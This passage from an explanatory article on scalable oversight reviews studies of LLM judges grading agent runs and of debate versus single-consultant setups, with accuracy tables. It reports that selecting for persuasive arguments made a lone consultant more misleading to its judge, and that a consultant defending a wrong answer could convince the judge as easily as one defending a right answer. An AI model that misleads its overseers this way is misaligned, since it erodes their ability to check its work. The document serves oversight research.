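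GPT-5 mini scored 45.1 on PowerPoint, which means that either more than half of the runs it accepted were failures or it rejected at least 59% of the successful ones. A judge without access can therefore wrongly reject many runs as well as wrongly accept many.

In some comparisons, though, the choice of model mattered more than access. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the transcripts alone, more than GPT-5 mini did with access. Judges with tools also have to decide what to inspect. Allowing DeepSeek more steps improved its scores, but making GPT-5 mini reason longer didn't always help.

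Screenshots also show only part of what happened. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons judges reject successful runs on phones. An agent may change a setting or delete a database entry without a visible effect, or the evidence may appear on an earlier screen while the judge relies on the last one. For such tasks, querying the phone's settings or database directly would give better evidence than another screenshot.

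### Debates about a passage the judge can't read

Some experiments suggest that judges can do well without seeing the evidence if two opposing systems describe it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. Two language models that could read the story debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and one for the wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in the story.

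For comparison, the team tested *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% |

Debate closed about 62% of the gap between the LLM judge's scores with no story and with the full story. The human judges came within a percentage point of the 89% scored by people who had read the story. However, that 89% comes from an earlier study with different readers, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had found clear. They expect people with the story to score higher than 89% on these questions.

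Debate gives the judge more evidence than a single report does. Each checked quotation shows the judge part of the story, and each debater has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. In the CUDA example, a second agent that gained from exposing mistakes could point out the discarded error message, but it would need a way to prove its claim. Khan and colleagues note that without checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

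They also tested the effect of making the models more persuasive, mainly by having each model write several arguments and keeping the most convincing. With a single consultant, the judge's accuracy fell. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, since selecting for approval made the only available description more misleading. In debates, accuracy rose because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. The team selected among arguments instead of training the models, so training could produce different results.

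*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-passage test on three datasets. All but the weakest judge did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article. The weakest judge did no better with debate than when answering without the article. Every judge did best when it could read the article.

In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-passage questions, but the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose its side and faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. Overall accuracy on these questions was higher with the lone consultant, because a judge who always agrees with it is right 88% of the time. That agreement is a problem for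 training because it also rewards the 12% of answers that are wrong.

Debate helps less consistently when no passage is hidden from the judge. On such tasks, Kenton and colleagues found little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about unfamiliar technologies and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant left it roughly unchanged. Among the LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

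The format of the debate matters too. In an early experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 90 seconds with the passage, and seeing one argument for each side didn't make them more accurate. Debate may also be limited by how strong the debaters are relative to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

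The results of Kenton and colleagues support letting a judge read the passage or inspect the database directly when it can. Debate is more useful when there is too much material for the judge to read, as long as the judge can still check the passages the debaters cite.
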